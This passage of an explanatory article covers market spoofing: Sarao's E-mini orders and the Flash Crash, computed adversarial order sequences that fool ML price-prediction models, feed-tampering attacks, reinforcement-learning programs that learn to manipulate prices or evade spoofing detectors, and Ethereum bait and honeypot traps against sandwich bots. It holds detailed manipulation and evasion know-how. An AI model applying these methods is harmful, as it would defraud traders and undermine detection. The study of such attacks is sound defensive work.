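Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman studied spoofing in a simulated market. *Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data* (2022) describes their two kinds of trader. Zero-intelligence traders follow simple rules, while heuristic belief learners use the order book. *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) describes how a heuristic belief learner chooses its price. From the record of earlier orders that succeeded or failed, it estimates the probability *q*(*p*) that an order at price *p* will find a partner in time. If the asset is worth *v* to a buyer, the buyer chooses the price that maximises

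*q*(*p*) × (*v* − *p*)

A low bid earns more if it succeeds but is less likely to do so.

Suppose an asset is worth 105 to a buyer that estimates a bid of 100 will succeed 80 per cent of the time and a bid of 102 will succeed 95 per cent of the time. The expected gains are 0.8 × 5 = 4 and 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, so the buyer bids 100. A spoofer who owns the asset then places large orders to buy at 100, which stay unfilled. The buyer treats them as failed bids and cuts its estimate for 100 to 50 per cent. The expected gain from bidding 100 falls to 2.5, so the buyer raises its bid to 102, and the spoofer can sell at the higher price.

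Fake orders cannot change the bid of a trader that ignores the order book, but such a trader also learns nothing from real orders. In this example, a buyer that always bids 102 expects to gain 2.85 whether or not anyone is spoofing. The learner gains 4 in an honest market and 2.85 in a spoofed one, so it does better than the fixed bidder in the first and equally well in the second. It would do worse only if the spoofer could push its bid even higher. If every trader ignored the order book, spoofing would mislead nobody, but honest orders would no longer help anyone find a good price.

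Researchers usually write the rules for simulated traders by hand. A simulation can therefore show how spoofing might work, but not how strongly a real market would react.

### Sarao's orders and gains

Sarao traded the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of American shares, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. One E-mini is worth $50 times the index, or about $58,000 at early May 2010 prices. Its price moves in steps called ticks, each worth $12.50 per contract.

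He hired programmers to adapt commercial trading software. His main program placed four to six large sell orders at several prices slightly above the best asking price, and moved them whenever the market moved. On the 12 days the CFTC examined as examples, these orders averaged 504 contracts, compared with 7 for other traders' orders. While the large orders were in the book, he typically sold contracts and bought them back more cheaply. After he cancelled the orders, he bought contracts and sold them as the price recovered.

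Sarao admitted to this in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), which gives his minimum gains from three methods:

| Method | Orders placed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of sell orders that followed the market | 19,888 | $9,667,258 |
| Orders that a program kept behind everyone else's at the same price | 2,136 | $1,319,792 |
| Brief orders for 2,000 contracts at the best price | 802 | $1,884,538 |

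The gain per trade was small. The CFTC's *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction* (2016), which settled the civil case, puts the average real order that he traded against a brief 2,000-contract order at 185.5 contracts. Dividing his gain from this method by the number of brief orders gives about $2,350 each, or just under $13 per real contract, which is almost exactly one tick. He made millions by repeating these large trades hundreds of times.

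In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent LaBerta (2015) put Sarao's net gain from E-mini trading on 6 May 2010 at $879,018. Sarao had made $876,823 two days earlier, when there was no crash. LaBerta estimated his total E-mini profits between 2010 and 2014 at about $40 million, which includes trades made when no fake orders were present. The three methods in the table account for $12,871,587, the amount Sarao admitted gaining unlawfully.

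He was extradited to the United States on 7 November 2016 and pleaded guilty two days later to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. The two counts carried a combined maximum of 30 years in prison. In the civil case, a judge ordered him to give up the $12.9 million, pay a penalty of twice that amount and never trade on US futures markets again.

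On 28 January 2020 the criminal court sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement, his lawyers at Dechert (2020) reported. He had already spent four months in a British jail. Prosecutors had asked the judge not to imprison him further because he had helped them identify other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

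### How much he contributed to the crash

The official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), is a report by the staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share trading. It traced the crash to one large investor's sale of E-minis in an already troubled market. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, summarised the crash as having "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. The investor then used an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion.

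The algorithm based its selling pace on the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the report as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). High-frequency traders, who use fast programs to buy and sell within moments, began passing the same contracts back and forth. This raised the trading volume, and a program that follows volume sells faster when volume rises, even if few buyers want to keep the contracts. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas an earlier program had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

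The report did not name the investor, but the press widely identified it as the fund manager Waddell & Reed (CNNMoney, 2010). The firm replied that its trades made up only 1 per cent of the day's volume (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*).

Fortune (2015) noted that regulators first alleged in April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, that market manipulation had played a part. The CFTC argued that Sarao's orders contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book, which contributed to a sudden shortage of buyers, which, together with other events, contributed to the crash. It did not claim that he had caused the crash by himself.

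The order of events, in Chicago time, provides evidence for and against the claim:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 am | Sarao starts an unusually long run of layered sell orders |
| 1:32 pm | The large investor's algorithm starts selling |
| 1:40 pm | Sarao cancels the layered orders |
| 1:41 pm | The steepest fall begins |
| 1:45 pm | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 1:51 pm | The investor's algorithm stops selling |

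Sarao's orders were large enough to matter. When he cancelled them, they totalled 3,600 contracts, almost as many as all the visible buy orders. Over the previous two hours, they made up 20 to 29 per cent of the visible sell orders, and the price fell 3.61 per cent.

The order book would still have been lopsided without his orders. If his 3,600 contracts were 29 per cent of the selling side, that side held about 12,400. With about 3,600 contracts on the buying side, the imbalance was −0.55, and removing his orders would have changed it to −0.42. If his share was 20 per cent, the imbalance was −0.67 with his orders and −0.60 without them. These estimates assume that nobody else's orders depended on his, so they understate his influence if his orders led other traders to sell or to withdraw offers to buy.

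Most of the fall before 1:40 probably had other causes too. The 3.61 per cent drop from that morning's price was about 167 ticks. Over the whole scheme, the program usually ran for about seven minutes at a time, and the price fell by an average of slightly more than one tick per run. A drop of that size every seven minutes from 11:17 to 1:40 would have added up to a few dozen ticks at most. The effect could have been larger that day because buyers were scarce.

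The timing of the cancellation is harder to reconcile with a large role for Sarao. Prices typically rebounded when he withdrew his layers, but this time they fell faster. By then, other forces pushing the price down evidently outweighed the effect of his withdrawal. However, he had not stopped completely. Between 12:33 and 1:45 he also placed 135 shorter-lived sell orders for a total of 32,046 contracts and cancelled 132 of them unfilled. The investor's algorithm, by contrast, sold about 35,000 contracts between 1:32 and 1:45, and those sales used up buyers' orders.

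Sarao also switched on his layering program 3,653 times over several years, and only one of those days had a market-wide crash. He could still have contributed to that crash, because the same orders could do more harm when the market was already short of buyers. When he settled the civil case, he admitted contributing to the imbalance and agreed never to deny the allegations publicly. The facts he admitted in the plea agreement describe his orders on 6 May but do not mention the crash. The evidence suggests that he made a fragile market somewhat worse and that the crash could well have happened without him.

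### What limits a spoofer

Any order in the book is a real offer until its owner cancels it. In February 2009, while Sarao was still developing his software, he complained to a programmer that he was "getting hit on my spoofs all the time and it's costing me money". He eventually reduced this risk greatly, and other traders fully or partly filled only 90 of his 19,888 layered orders. LaBerta stated that nobody filled any of the layered orders on 6 May, but according to the consent order, other traders filled 81 contracts.

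The potential loss was much larger than the typical gain. If someone had bought all 3,600 contracts on offer that afternoon, Sarao would have sold about $200 million worth of futures, and a 1 per cent rise in the index would have cost him about $2 million. Futures traders place orders through brokers, who require customers to put up money to back those orders. Sarao's broker also reviewed his finances when it set his trading limits, so a stranger with a few thousand dollars could not have placed the same orders.

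The exchange also rejected any single E-mini order for more than 2,000 contracts. This limit applied to each order rather than to a trader's total, so Sarao could still have 3,600 contracts on offer in six orders. The exchange's other safeguard on 6 May, the five-second pause, responded to the falling price rather than to any particular order. It gave people time to enter, change or cancel orders, and CME Group (2010) credits it with helping the market recover.

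Other traders could not see who had placed an order, but every order carried a code that identified the trader to the exchange, so investigators could reconstruct Sarao's activity years later. His behaviour stood out even at the time. On 6 May he changed orders for more than 20 million contracts, counting a contract again each time he changed its order, while the rest of the market changed fewer than 19 million.

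Exchanges noticed Sarao's orders. CME first contacted him in March 2009 about orders he had entered and cancelled before the market opened. In a letter dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, it reminded him that traders must enter such orders in good faith. He told his broker that he had called the exchange and been rude to its staff. He assured the German exchange Eurex that he placed and deleted all his orders by hand. Surveillance provided the evidence to convict him, but he went on spoofing E-minis until April 2015, six years after CME first contacted him.

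### Proving an intention to cancel

Cancelling an order is legal and common. On the CFTC's 12 example days, other traders cancelled nearly half of their similarly large orders without trading any part of them. US law therefore defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A trader who changes his mind because of new information does not break this rule, even if he cancels within a second.

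An order can be a spoof even if it stays open for a long time. The spoofing count Sarao pleaded guilty to concerned five orders for a total of 1,500 contracts, which he placed on 10 March 2014 and cancelled after nearly an hour and a half. They were illegal because he had never intended to trade them.

Written messages make a trader's intention easier to prove. In 2009, Sarao told a programmer that he wanted to "spoof" the market down when he had bet on a fall. He also asked for software that would cancel an order if the market price came close to it, which makes little sense for someone who wants to sell. Without such messages, prosecutors would have to rely more on trading patterns, such as the fact that he cancelled more than 99 per cent of his layered orders unfilled on the example days.

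The spoofing ban in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 took effect on 16 July 2011, more than a year after the Flash Crash. For Sarao's orders on 6 May 2010, the CFTC relied on the older ban on price manipulation, which is harder to prove. It had to establish that Sarao could influence the price, that he meant to do so, that the price became artificial, and that he caused this, whereas the spoofing ban requires no effect on the price.

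Other traders have spoofed the same market. In 2021 a court banned Jiongsheng Zhao, a trader based in Australia, from trading futures for five years and ordered him to give up $21,000, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 8395-21* (2021). Sarao had to give up far more for the same kind of conduct.

Under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, the test for manipulation starts with an order's effect on the market rather than the trader's plan to cancel it. A large order that the trader cancels before anyone can fill it can still give a misleading signal about supply or demand.

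## Computed order sequences against price-prediction models

Sarao's software followed simple rules about where to place fake orders. An attacker who has a copy of a price-prediction model can instead calculate which orders would change its forecast most. Goldblum and colleagues tested this on recorded Nasdaq data. In their first tests, orders worth about $24,000 made most of one model's correct forecasts wrong, but the attacks required information that nobody has while the market is open. Without that information, the attacks still worked on a minority of inputs.

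### The average that the models read

The single number that the models read from each snapshot of the order book is a size-weighted average of the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices. If *p*ᵢ is a price and *s*ᵢ the number of shares at that price,

SWA = Σ *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *s*ᵢ

where both sums cover all twenty prices. An invented book with two levels on each side shows how an order affects it:

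| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $9.02 | 6,000 |
| Sell | $9.01 | 4,000 |
| Buy | $9.00 | 4,000 |
| Buy | $8.99 | 6,000 |

The 20,000 shares are worth $180,100 in total, so the average price is $9.005. Adding an order to sell 2,000 shares at $9.02 brings the total to $198,140 for 22,000 shares and raises the average to about $9.0064. Extra sell orders usually suggest that a price will fall, but here they raise the average because their price is above it. Adding an order to buy 2,000 shares at $8.99 instead would lower the average to about $9.0036.

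In general, if the book holds *S* shares with an average of *m*, an order for *q* shares at price *p* changes the average by

*q*(*p* − *m*)/(*S* + *q*)

The farther an order's price is from the average, therefore, the more each share moves the average. These orders are also the least likely to fill, which makes this measure convenient for an attacker. But the attacker cannot push the average above the highest of the twenty prices or below the lowest.

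### Carrying an order forward

A model's input covers 60 seconds, with one average for each snapshot taken every hundredth of a second, so it contains 6,000 averages. Because the attacker can only place orders, Goldblum and colleagues wrote a simple simulation of what happens to an order once it is in the order book.

The simulation adds the attacker's shares to every later snapshot that includes the order's price, until the recording shows a trade at that price. It then treats the order as filled and removes it. Suppose the attacker offers 2,000 shares at $9.02 after 10 seconds, and the first recorded trade at $9.02 comes after 40 seconds. If $9.02 stays among the visible prices, the order changes 3,000 averages in a row before the attacker sells the shares, and he cannot change one of those averages without changing the next.

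The simulation may remove the attacker's orders too early, because on a real exchange a small trade might fill only the orders ahead of them. It also assumes that everyone else's orders stay exactly as Nasdaq recorded them.

### Orders computed with hindsight

Goldblum and colleagues used data on Ford, General Electric and Nvidia shares from the first hour of trading on days in September and October 2019. For each company, they used 16 days to train the models and the next four to test them. They trained three types of model:

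- a linear model, which gives each input a weight and adds up the results;
- a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network;
- an LSTM, a neural network that reads the series in order and retains a memory of earlier values.

For each test minute, a program calculated how additional orders would affect the model's error. It increased the most damaging orders in small steps, rounding them to whole shares, until the forecast became wrong or the orders exceeded $100,000. For comparison, the researchers placed random orders worth over $2 million.

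| Share and model | Accuracy before | Change with random orders | Change with computed orders | Average value of computed orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.66% | −0.27 points | −18.00 points | $26,808 |
| Ford, MLP | 36.56% | −3.44 | −29.34 | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.40% | −0.86 | −14.64 | $10,340 |
| General Electric, linear | 36.41% | −1.38 | −16.88 | $34,513 |
| General Electric, MLP | 36.87% | −3.22 | −27.00 | $23,853 |
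| General Electric, LSTM | 35.65% | −2.64 | −15.06 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.15% | +3.32 | −5.17 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, MLP | 35.69% | −1.30 | −8.09 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.11% | −1.23 | −1.55 | $5,327 |

The computed orders cut the Ford MLP's accuracy to 7.22 per cent, spoiling about 80 per cent of its correct forecasts, though they made up only 0.4 per cent of the shares in the book. The average cost to the attacker was under $1 before fees, because few orders filled and the price was about as likely to move in his favour as against him. A single attack could cost more. At about $9 a share, $24,055 buys some 2,670 Ford shares, so if every order filled and the price then moved one cent against the attacker, he would lose about $27.

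The Ford MLP was only 3.2 points more accurate than chance, which was 33.3 per cent. Goldblum and colleagues write that random orders barely impaired the models, but these orders lowered the Ford MLP's accuracy by 3.44 points, which removed its advantage over chance. Random orders don't always reduce accuracy, since they made the linear Nvidia model 3.32 points more accurate. The computed orders pushed accuracy far below chance, which is possible only because the attacker knew the right answer and steered the model away from it.

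The model for Nvidia was harder to fool because Nvidia's shares cost about $180 each and traded at roughly a fifth of Ford's volume. The money that buys 2,670 Ford shares buys about 134 Nvidia shares. In a thin order book, each added share also moves the average by a larger step. The program calculated orders in fractions of a share, and rounding them to whole shares spoiled the result. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that models for such stocks are generally harder to fool, at least when the models use this average as an input. A program that searched only whole numbers of shares might do better, but they did not test one.

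No trader could carry out these attacks, because they required knowing the victim's model, the whole minute of data in advance, and whether the average would then rise, fall or stay level. The attacker used that last fact to push the forecast away from the correct outcome.

### A sequence fixed in advance

The researchers then removed all three advantages. They calculated a single sequence of orders that worked across many past minutes, then used it unchanged on test days the program had not seen. The sequence aimed at one chosen forecast, such as a fall, so the attacker didn't need to know how the price would move. To test whether the attacker needed the victim's model, they prepared one sequence on the linear model and one on the MLP, and tried both on all three types of model. An attempt counted only if the model's original forecast was correct and different from the one the attacker wanted.

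| Victim (Ford data) | Fooled by the sequence prepared on the linear model | Fooled by the sequence prepared on the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.90% |
| MLP | 23.75% | 36.10% |
| LSTM | 31.21% | 40.46% |

Sequences computed on a different type of model fooled the victim model for 11.90 to 40.46 per cent of eligible inputs. The LSTM was the easiest to fool, although it had lost the least accuracy in the first test on Ford. Goldblum and colleagues think its structure had hidden the information the first attack needed, a problem known as gradient masking. A sequence computed on another model does not require that information from the LSTM, so the LSTM's earlier resistance was misleading.

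If the LSTM's correct forecasts were spread evenly over the three labels, about 24 per cent of all inputs were eligible. The more effective sequence changed about 40 per cent of those, which would be about a tenth of all inputs. The researchers report no comparison of the fixed sequences with random orders, so it's unclear how many of these forecasts an arbitrary disturbance would also have changed.

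The sequences resemble spoofing, although nobody programmed the attack to imitate it. One sequence added orders to alternate sides of the book, making the average dip and recover, and the models apparently predicted that it would return to its earlier level. Some of the hindsight attacks also concentrated their orders at the edges of the visible book, as spoofers do. But the fixed sequences only add orders, so whether they would count as spoofing depends on what the trader intends to do with the orders afterwards.

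The computed orders were much smaller than Sarao's layers, which made up at least a fifth of the visible sell orders on the afternoon of the Flash Crash. One sequence, computed without a limit on size, fooled a model on 157 of 341 correctly classified inputs, and its orders made up 3.8 per cent of the shares in the book. A second sequence, computed with a penalty for size, made up 0.9 per cent of the shares and fooled the model on 123 of the inputs. Goldblum and colleagues warn that regulators may find computed orders harder to detect than handmade ones.

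An outsider would still have trouble timing the attack, because the sequence fits a particular 60-second window and the outsider doesn't know when the victim's window begins. If the victim's program updates its forecast continuously, the same orders would fall at a different position in each new window. The researchers did not test sequences that start early or late.

### From a wrong forecast to a loss

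The attacked models were simple ones that Goldblum and colleagues built as a testbed, and the substitute models used the same input, time window and training data. A real firm's model might also use the best prices, recent trades or data from other markets. An outsider who guessed these inputs wrongly could expect the attack to transfer less well than it did in the study.

The models also forecast an average price at which nobody can trade. This average can rise while the best buying and selling prices stay the same, so even a correct forecast may earn nothing. A wrong forecast can lose money only if the firm's execution rules turn it into an order, and those rules may require a larger expected gain or confirmation from a second model.

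Suppose a fooled program buys 1,000 Ford shares at $9.01, then reverses the trade by selling them at $9.00. It loses $10 before fees. The attacker collects that money only if the program trades with him both times, and other traders may be ahead of him in the queue. He could earn more from a program that trades in large amounts and moves the price, but the result depends on how other traders respond.

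### Changing the feed instead of the book

An attacker who controls the victim's data feed can bypass the order book. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) adds a small fixed pattern to the prices that reach a trading program. It considers three attackers: someone who intercepts the connection between a broker and a customer, a dishonest broker, and someone who has hacked a broker. All three have access to the victim's private feed, so none is an outsider.

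The three neural networks used 25 minutes of prices to predict whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes. They were correct about two-thirds of the time on American shares in early 2018. The pattern changed prices by about 0.02 per cent, or a few cents on a $141 share. On average, it made the networks predict a rise in more than 92 per cent of cases, although the price rose in only half. Random changes of the same size shifted the proportion of predicted rises by no more than two percentage points.

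The pattern also transferred between the three networks about 93 to 95 per cent of the time on IBM and Apple data. Nehemya and colleagues attribute this partly to the networks using the same code to prepare their input. The pattern worked less well in one week of February 2018, when the market dropped sharply several times, probably because they had computed it from calmer days.

These rates are much higher than those of the fixed order sequences, but the studies differ in their networks, shares, forecasting periods and definitions of success, as well as in the kind of access. Direct access still has clear advantages for the attacker, who can set the false prices exactly and doesn't risk buying or selling any shares.

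It also allows a simple defence, in which a trader buys data from several brokers and discards prices that don't match. This costs money, and small differences in timing can cause false alarms. The comparison would not expose the order sequences of Goldblum and colleagues, because every broker would correctly report the same orders. Two other defences did poorly. Detectors either missed the altered data or raised many false alarms, even when the researchers trained them on the exact pattern. Retraining a network on altered data cut the attack's success rate from over 90 to about 70 per cent, but also cut the network's accuracy on genuine data from almost 70 to just under 60 per cent.

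Nehemya and colleagues also criticise attacks through the order book, arguing that the book may change completely before the attacker has placed his orders, which limits the method to shares that trade little. The Nvidia result is evidence against that limit, since the share with the lowest volume was the hardest to attack. Computing the order sequence in advance avoids part of the delay, but other traders can still change the book while the attacker is placing the orders.

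### When other traders respond

Goldblum and colleagues used market replay, in which a computer feeds recorded orders back in their original sequence. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) explains that a replayed market hardly adapts to a new participant, so a strategy may exploit conditions that would disappear if others could respond. The paper's alternative is an interactive simulation, in which artificial traders respond to the current state of the market, though it's unclear how closely they resemble real traders. Researchers still use replay, partly because it needs no assumptions about how other traders behave. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) tests trading programs with replay and acknowledges that this method omits other participants' reactions.

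Other traders' reactions could help or hurt an attack on a forecast. They might buy the shares the attacker has offered, which would leave him with real trades and remove the false signal. If they believed the signal instead, they might sell and push the price down, which would make the victim's forecast of a fall correct.

In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) tested an attack in a simulated market whose participants do react. The market had one market maker and 40 investors, each of whom only bought or only sold. The market maker compared the total size of the buy orders with that of the sell orders, and moved both its quotes towards the heavier side. Only the direction of the imbalance mattered, so when the two sides were almost equal, a very small order could reverse the direction in which the quotes moved.

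The attacker saw only the anonymous order book. He trained his own model to predict the market's next move and calculated which changes to the book would mislead it. He placed one-unit orders at various prices and cancelled any that remained before the next round. The book typically held 4 to 19 units at each price. For comparison, Miot replaced him with a trader who placed similar orders at random. Each version of the market ran for a million rounds.

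| Market | Market maker's median profit | Market maker's mean profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither extra trader | 54,000 | 177,000 |
| With the random trader | 95% of that | 71% of that |
| With the attacker | 92% of that | 67% of that |

Most of the damage therefore came from having another trader in the market, and computing the orders added only 3 or 4 percentage points. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, while each investor's average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000, so he had in effect paid to move money from the market maker to the investors. That might be acceptable to someone who wanted to harm a competitor rather than make a profit. Miot used a simple attack and says that a profitable one would need more work.

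Newer simulators base their traders' behaviour on market data. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) uses two years of data on four American shares that traded at around $30. In its simulator, the chance of each new order, cancellation or trade depends on the order imbalance at the best buying and selling prices, so an order deeper in the book doesn't affect these chances until its price becomes the best one. Orders at the edges of the book might therefore fool a model that uses the size-weighted average without affecting these simulated traders.

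Noble and colleagues also cite evidence that fast traders racing to act on the same signal produce bursts of almost simultaneous orders. These bursts occur about once a minute in each share and account for around 20 per cent of trading, so a one-minute attack would typically coincide with one.

Other teams train neural networks to generate the market's order messages one after another. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five such generators respond when someone else trades. Each test inserted a series of 100 small orders and was run twice. The exchange filled the orders in both runs, but the generator received them in its input in only one. The difference between the runs is the response of the simulated traders, without the direct effect of the orders using up shares.

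The price responded measurably to the inserted orders for every generator on all five shares tested. In real markets, the effect of a large order grows roughly with the square root of its size, so doubling the order raises the effect by a factor of about 1.4. In the generators, the factor was between about 1.5 and 2.3. After a real order ends, its effect on the price fades to between half and two-thirds of its peak, but in the generators it did not fade. An attack tested in a generator could therefore seem to have a longer-lasting effect than it would in a real market. The inserted orders traded immediately, so the test doesn't show how the generators respond to orders that wait in the order book, as an attacker's would.

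Simulating a full minute is also difficult for these generators. Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, measured how far one of them drifted from real order data for Google stock. Its error tripled over 500 messages, but grew only 2.3-fold after additional training. At the average rate in their test data, 500 messages take about two seconds, and a minute contains nearly 16,000. Bismuth and colleagues call a realistic response to inserted orders the "missing prerequisite" for training and testing trading programs. None of these teams has run the order sequences of Goldblum and colleagues in its simulator.

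### Trading programs that learn to manipulate

A program can also learn to manipulate a market without a particular model to fool. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained one to start and finish with no shares, so that it could profit only by moving the price with its own trades. In their simulated market, a trade of *v* shares permanently moves the price by an amount proportional to

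|*v*|^δ

with δ = 0.1. Buying 1,000 shares therefore moves the price only about 1.6 times as far as buying ten. Timber Hill's program was the extreme case, δ = 0, because it moved its quotes equally far after any trade.

The program found profitable manipulation when random price movements were moderate, even with limited training data. It did better than a method that was given the form of the price rule but had to estimate its parameters from the same amount of data. When random movements were large, neither method found a way to profit. The study simulated the market with a fixed formula, whereas Timber Hill's staff eventually changed their program. The exponent of 0.1 also makes manipulation easier than the square-root pattern would suggest, although that pattern describes whole large orders rather than single trades.

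Developers can also use a learning adversary to train a trading program. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) describes a market maker trained against an adversary that controls the price trend and the supply of orders. No outsider has that much control, so the training may prepare the market maker for bad conditions in general but not for a particular sequence of orders.

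*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises two earlier studies in which the manipulator had to act through trades or orders. In one, a program trained only to maximise profit began manipulating a financial benchmark. In the other, Wang and Wellman adapted spoofing orders to evade increasingly accurate detectors, and the orders became less effective at moving the price.

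## Bait transactions against Ethereum trading bots

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together, and people use it to trade digital tokens without a broker. A trade usually waits in a public queue, the mempool, until one of those computers adds it to a batch of transactions called a block. A new block joins the record about every 12 seconds. Anyone can read the queue, and trading bots watch it for trades they can profit from. A stranger can post a transaction and see which bots react, whereas the attackers in the Nasdaq study had to calculate how a price model would respond to their orders.

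The bots profit from the order of transactions within a block. Whoever assembles a block can see users' trades before they are final and take advantage of them (Torpey, 2026, *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M*). Traders call the extra profit maximal extractable value, or MEV.

### How a sandwich trade works

Many tokens trade through pools instead of an order book. A pool holds a stock of a token and a stock of ether, Ethereum's own currency, and a program swaps one for the other. In a common design, the constant-product pool, the program sets the price so that

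*x* × *y* = *k*

where *x* is the amount of ether in the pool, *y* is the number of tokens, and *k* stays the same after every trade, ignoring fees. Someone who pays in Δ*x* ether therefore receives

Δ*y* = *y*Δ*x*/(*x* + Δ*x*)

tokens. Each purchase leaves more ether and fewer tokens in the pool, so the next buyer pays more.

Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and 132,000 tokens, and a user posts a purchase for 10 ether. If nobody interferes, she receives 12,000 tokens. A bot that sees her purchase in the queue can buy just before her and sell just after:

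| Step | Ether in pool | Tokens in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 132,000 | |
| Bot pays 10 ether | 110 | 120,000 | Bot receives 12,000 tokens |
| User pays 10 ether | 120 | 110,000 | User receives 10,000 tokens |
| Bot sells 12,000 tokens | 108.2 | 122,000 | Bot receives 11.8 ether |

The bot gains 1.8 ether before fees, and the user gets a sixth fewer tokens. This is called a sandwich trade, or sandwich attack. In a pool ten times as large, the same purchases would earn the bot only 0.2 ether. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) also finds that sandwiching pays better in small pools.

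The bot has to get its purchase into the block before the user's trade and its sale after it. *MEV Ecosystem Evolution From Ethereum 1.0* (2024) describes the original method, which is to offer a higher fee than the user for the purchase and a slightly lower one for the sale. Bots now also tip the specialists who assemble blocks.

Between its two trades, the bot holds 12,000 tokens. If the user's purchase fails, the bot can sell them back for the 10 ether it paid and lose only the fees. But if somebody sells 120,000 tokens into the pool first, the pool is left with 55 ether and 240,000 tokens, and the bot's tokens will fetch only 2.6 ether. The bot is exposed for one position in the block rather than for a length of time, so an attacker must either control what comes next in the block or choose a token that the bot cannot resell.

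### Traps that any user can set

A sandwich bot will buy any token if a pending purchase of it looks profitable to sandwich. An attacker can therefore create a token, set up a pool for it and post a purchase as bait. Anyone can do this on Ethereum, and the token's creator writes the code that controls transfers. *Why Trick Me* (2023) describes "honeypot" tokens, which people can buy from a pool but cannot sell back to it.

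In March 2021, the bot trader Nathan Worsley released two tokens, Salmonella and Listeria, as an early trap for sandwich bots (CoinDesk, 2021). He made 130 ether, then worth about $250,000, in a few hours. One victim was Ethermine, a mining pool that had announced its own MEV trading that week.

According to Global Crypto, bots already simulated a sandwich before sending it and dropped it if it would lose money. So a trap token has to look sellable in the simulation but behave differently in the real trade. *Why Trick Me* notes that some honeypots start blocking sales only later, for example once enough people have bought.

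Sandwich bots still often trade honeypot tokens. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* estimates that, among tokens with at least 100 trades, about 68 per cent of honeypots had undergone at least one sandwich attack, compared with 90 per cent of tokens that people could sell. These figures do not count bots that lost money. A completed sandwich includes a sale, so in those cases the honeypot was probably not yet blocking sales, or its creator had exempted the trader.

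A larger trap caught one of the best-known sandwich bots, JaredFromSubway.eth, in June 2026. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* reports that the attacker offered it fake tokens over 97 blocks and let it make small, real profits. During these trades, the bot gave the attacker's programs permission to spend its funds. The trades didn't use the permissions and the bot never revoked them, so the attacker eventually used them to take about $2.6 million in ether and $4.9 million in tokens tied to the dollar.

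The bot's operator sent the attacker a message that began "Well played", asked for about half the money back within 48 hours and threatened legal action. The attacker had changed what a working trading system did with real money, and had needed no access to the bot's code or to the software that builds blocks.

### Twelve seconds in April 2023

In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took about $25 million from trading bots in 12 seconds. Besides baiting the bots, they had to sell tokens immediately after the bots had bought them, which *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* calls "an extremely challenging task" for an ordinary trader.

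The brothers could do it because they ran validators, computers that take turns proposing Ethereum's next block. Most validators use software called MEV-Boost to get a block assembled by a specialist, through an intermediary called a relay. The relay normally keeps the contents hidden until the validator has signed a commitment to publish the block unchanged. Otherwise the validator's operator could read the bots' trades and rearrange them for profit.

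BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026) describe what happened. The brothers posted eight bait transactions, timed for their own validator's turn, and several bots prepared sandwiches around them. The validator then sent the relay a false commitment. The relay did not check it properly and revealed the block. The brothers published a different block, which kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens at the price those purchases had raised, leaving the bots with almost worthless tokens. Under Ethereum's rules, the validator lost about 1 ether, or $1,800 at the time.

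The steps required different kinds of access:

| Step | What it required |
|---|---|
| Posting the bait | An Ethereum account and money for the purchases |
| Publishing the block | A validator whose turn it was |
| Reading and replacing the trades in time | A flaw in the relay's software |

Any user could have posted the bait, and anyone who puts up the required deposit can run a validator. But the bots had sent their trades privately, and the flaw let the brothers read them early. An outsider, as defined here, has no such access. Without the flaw, the bots would probably have completed their sandwiches and the brothers would have lost money on the bait. The $25 million came from combining bait with a software exploit, so it is weak evidence of what bait can achieve alone.

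### From indictment to acquittal

Prosecutors in New York charged the brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering, and unsealed the indictment on 15 May 2024, according to the IRS's *Two brothers arrested for attacking the Ethereum blockchain* (2024). Arnold & Porter's *Who Is the Real Victim?* (2024) quotes the prosecutors' claim that the conduct called "the very integrity of the blockchain into question".

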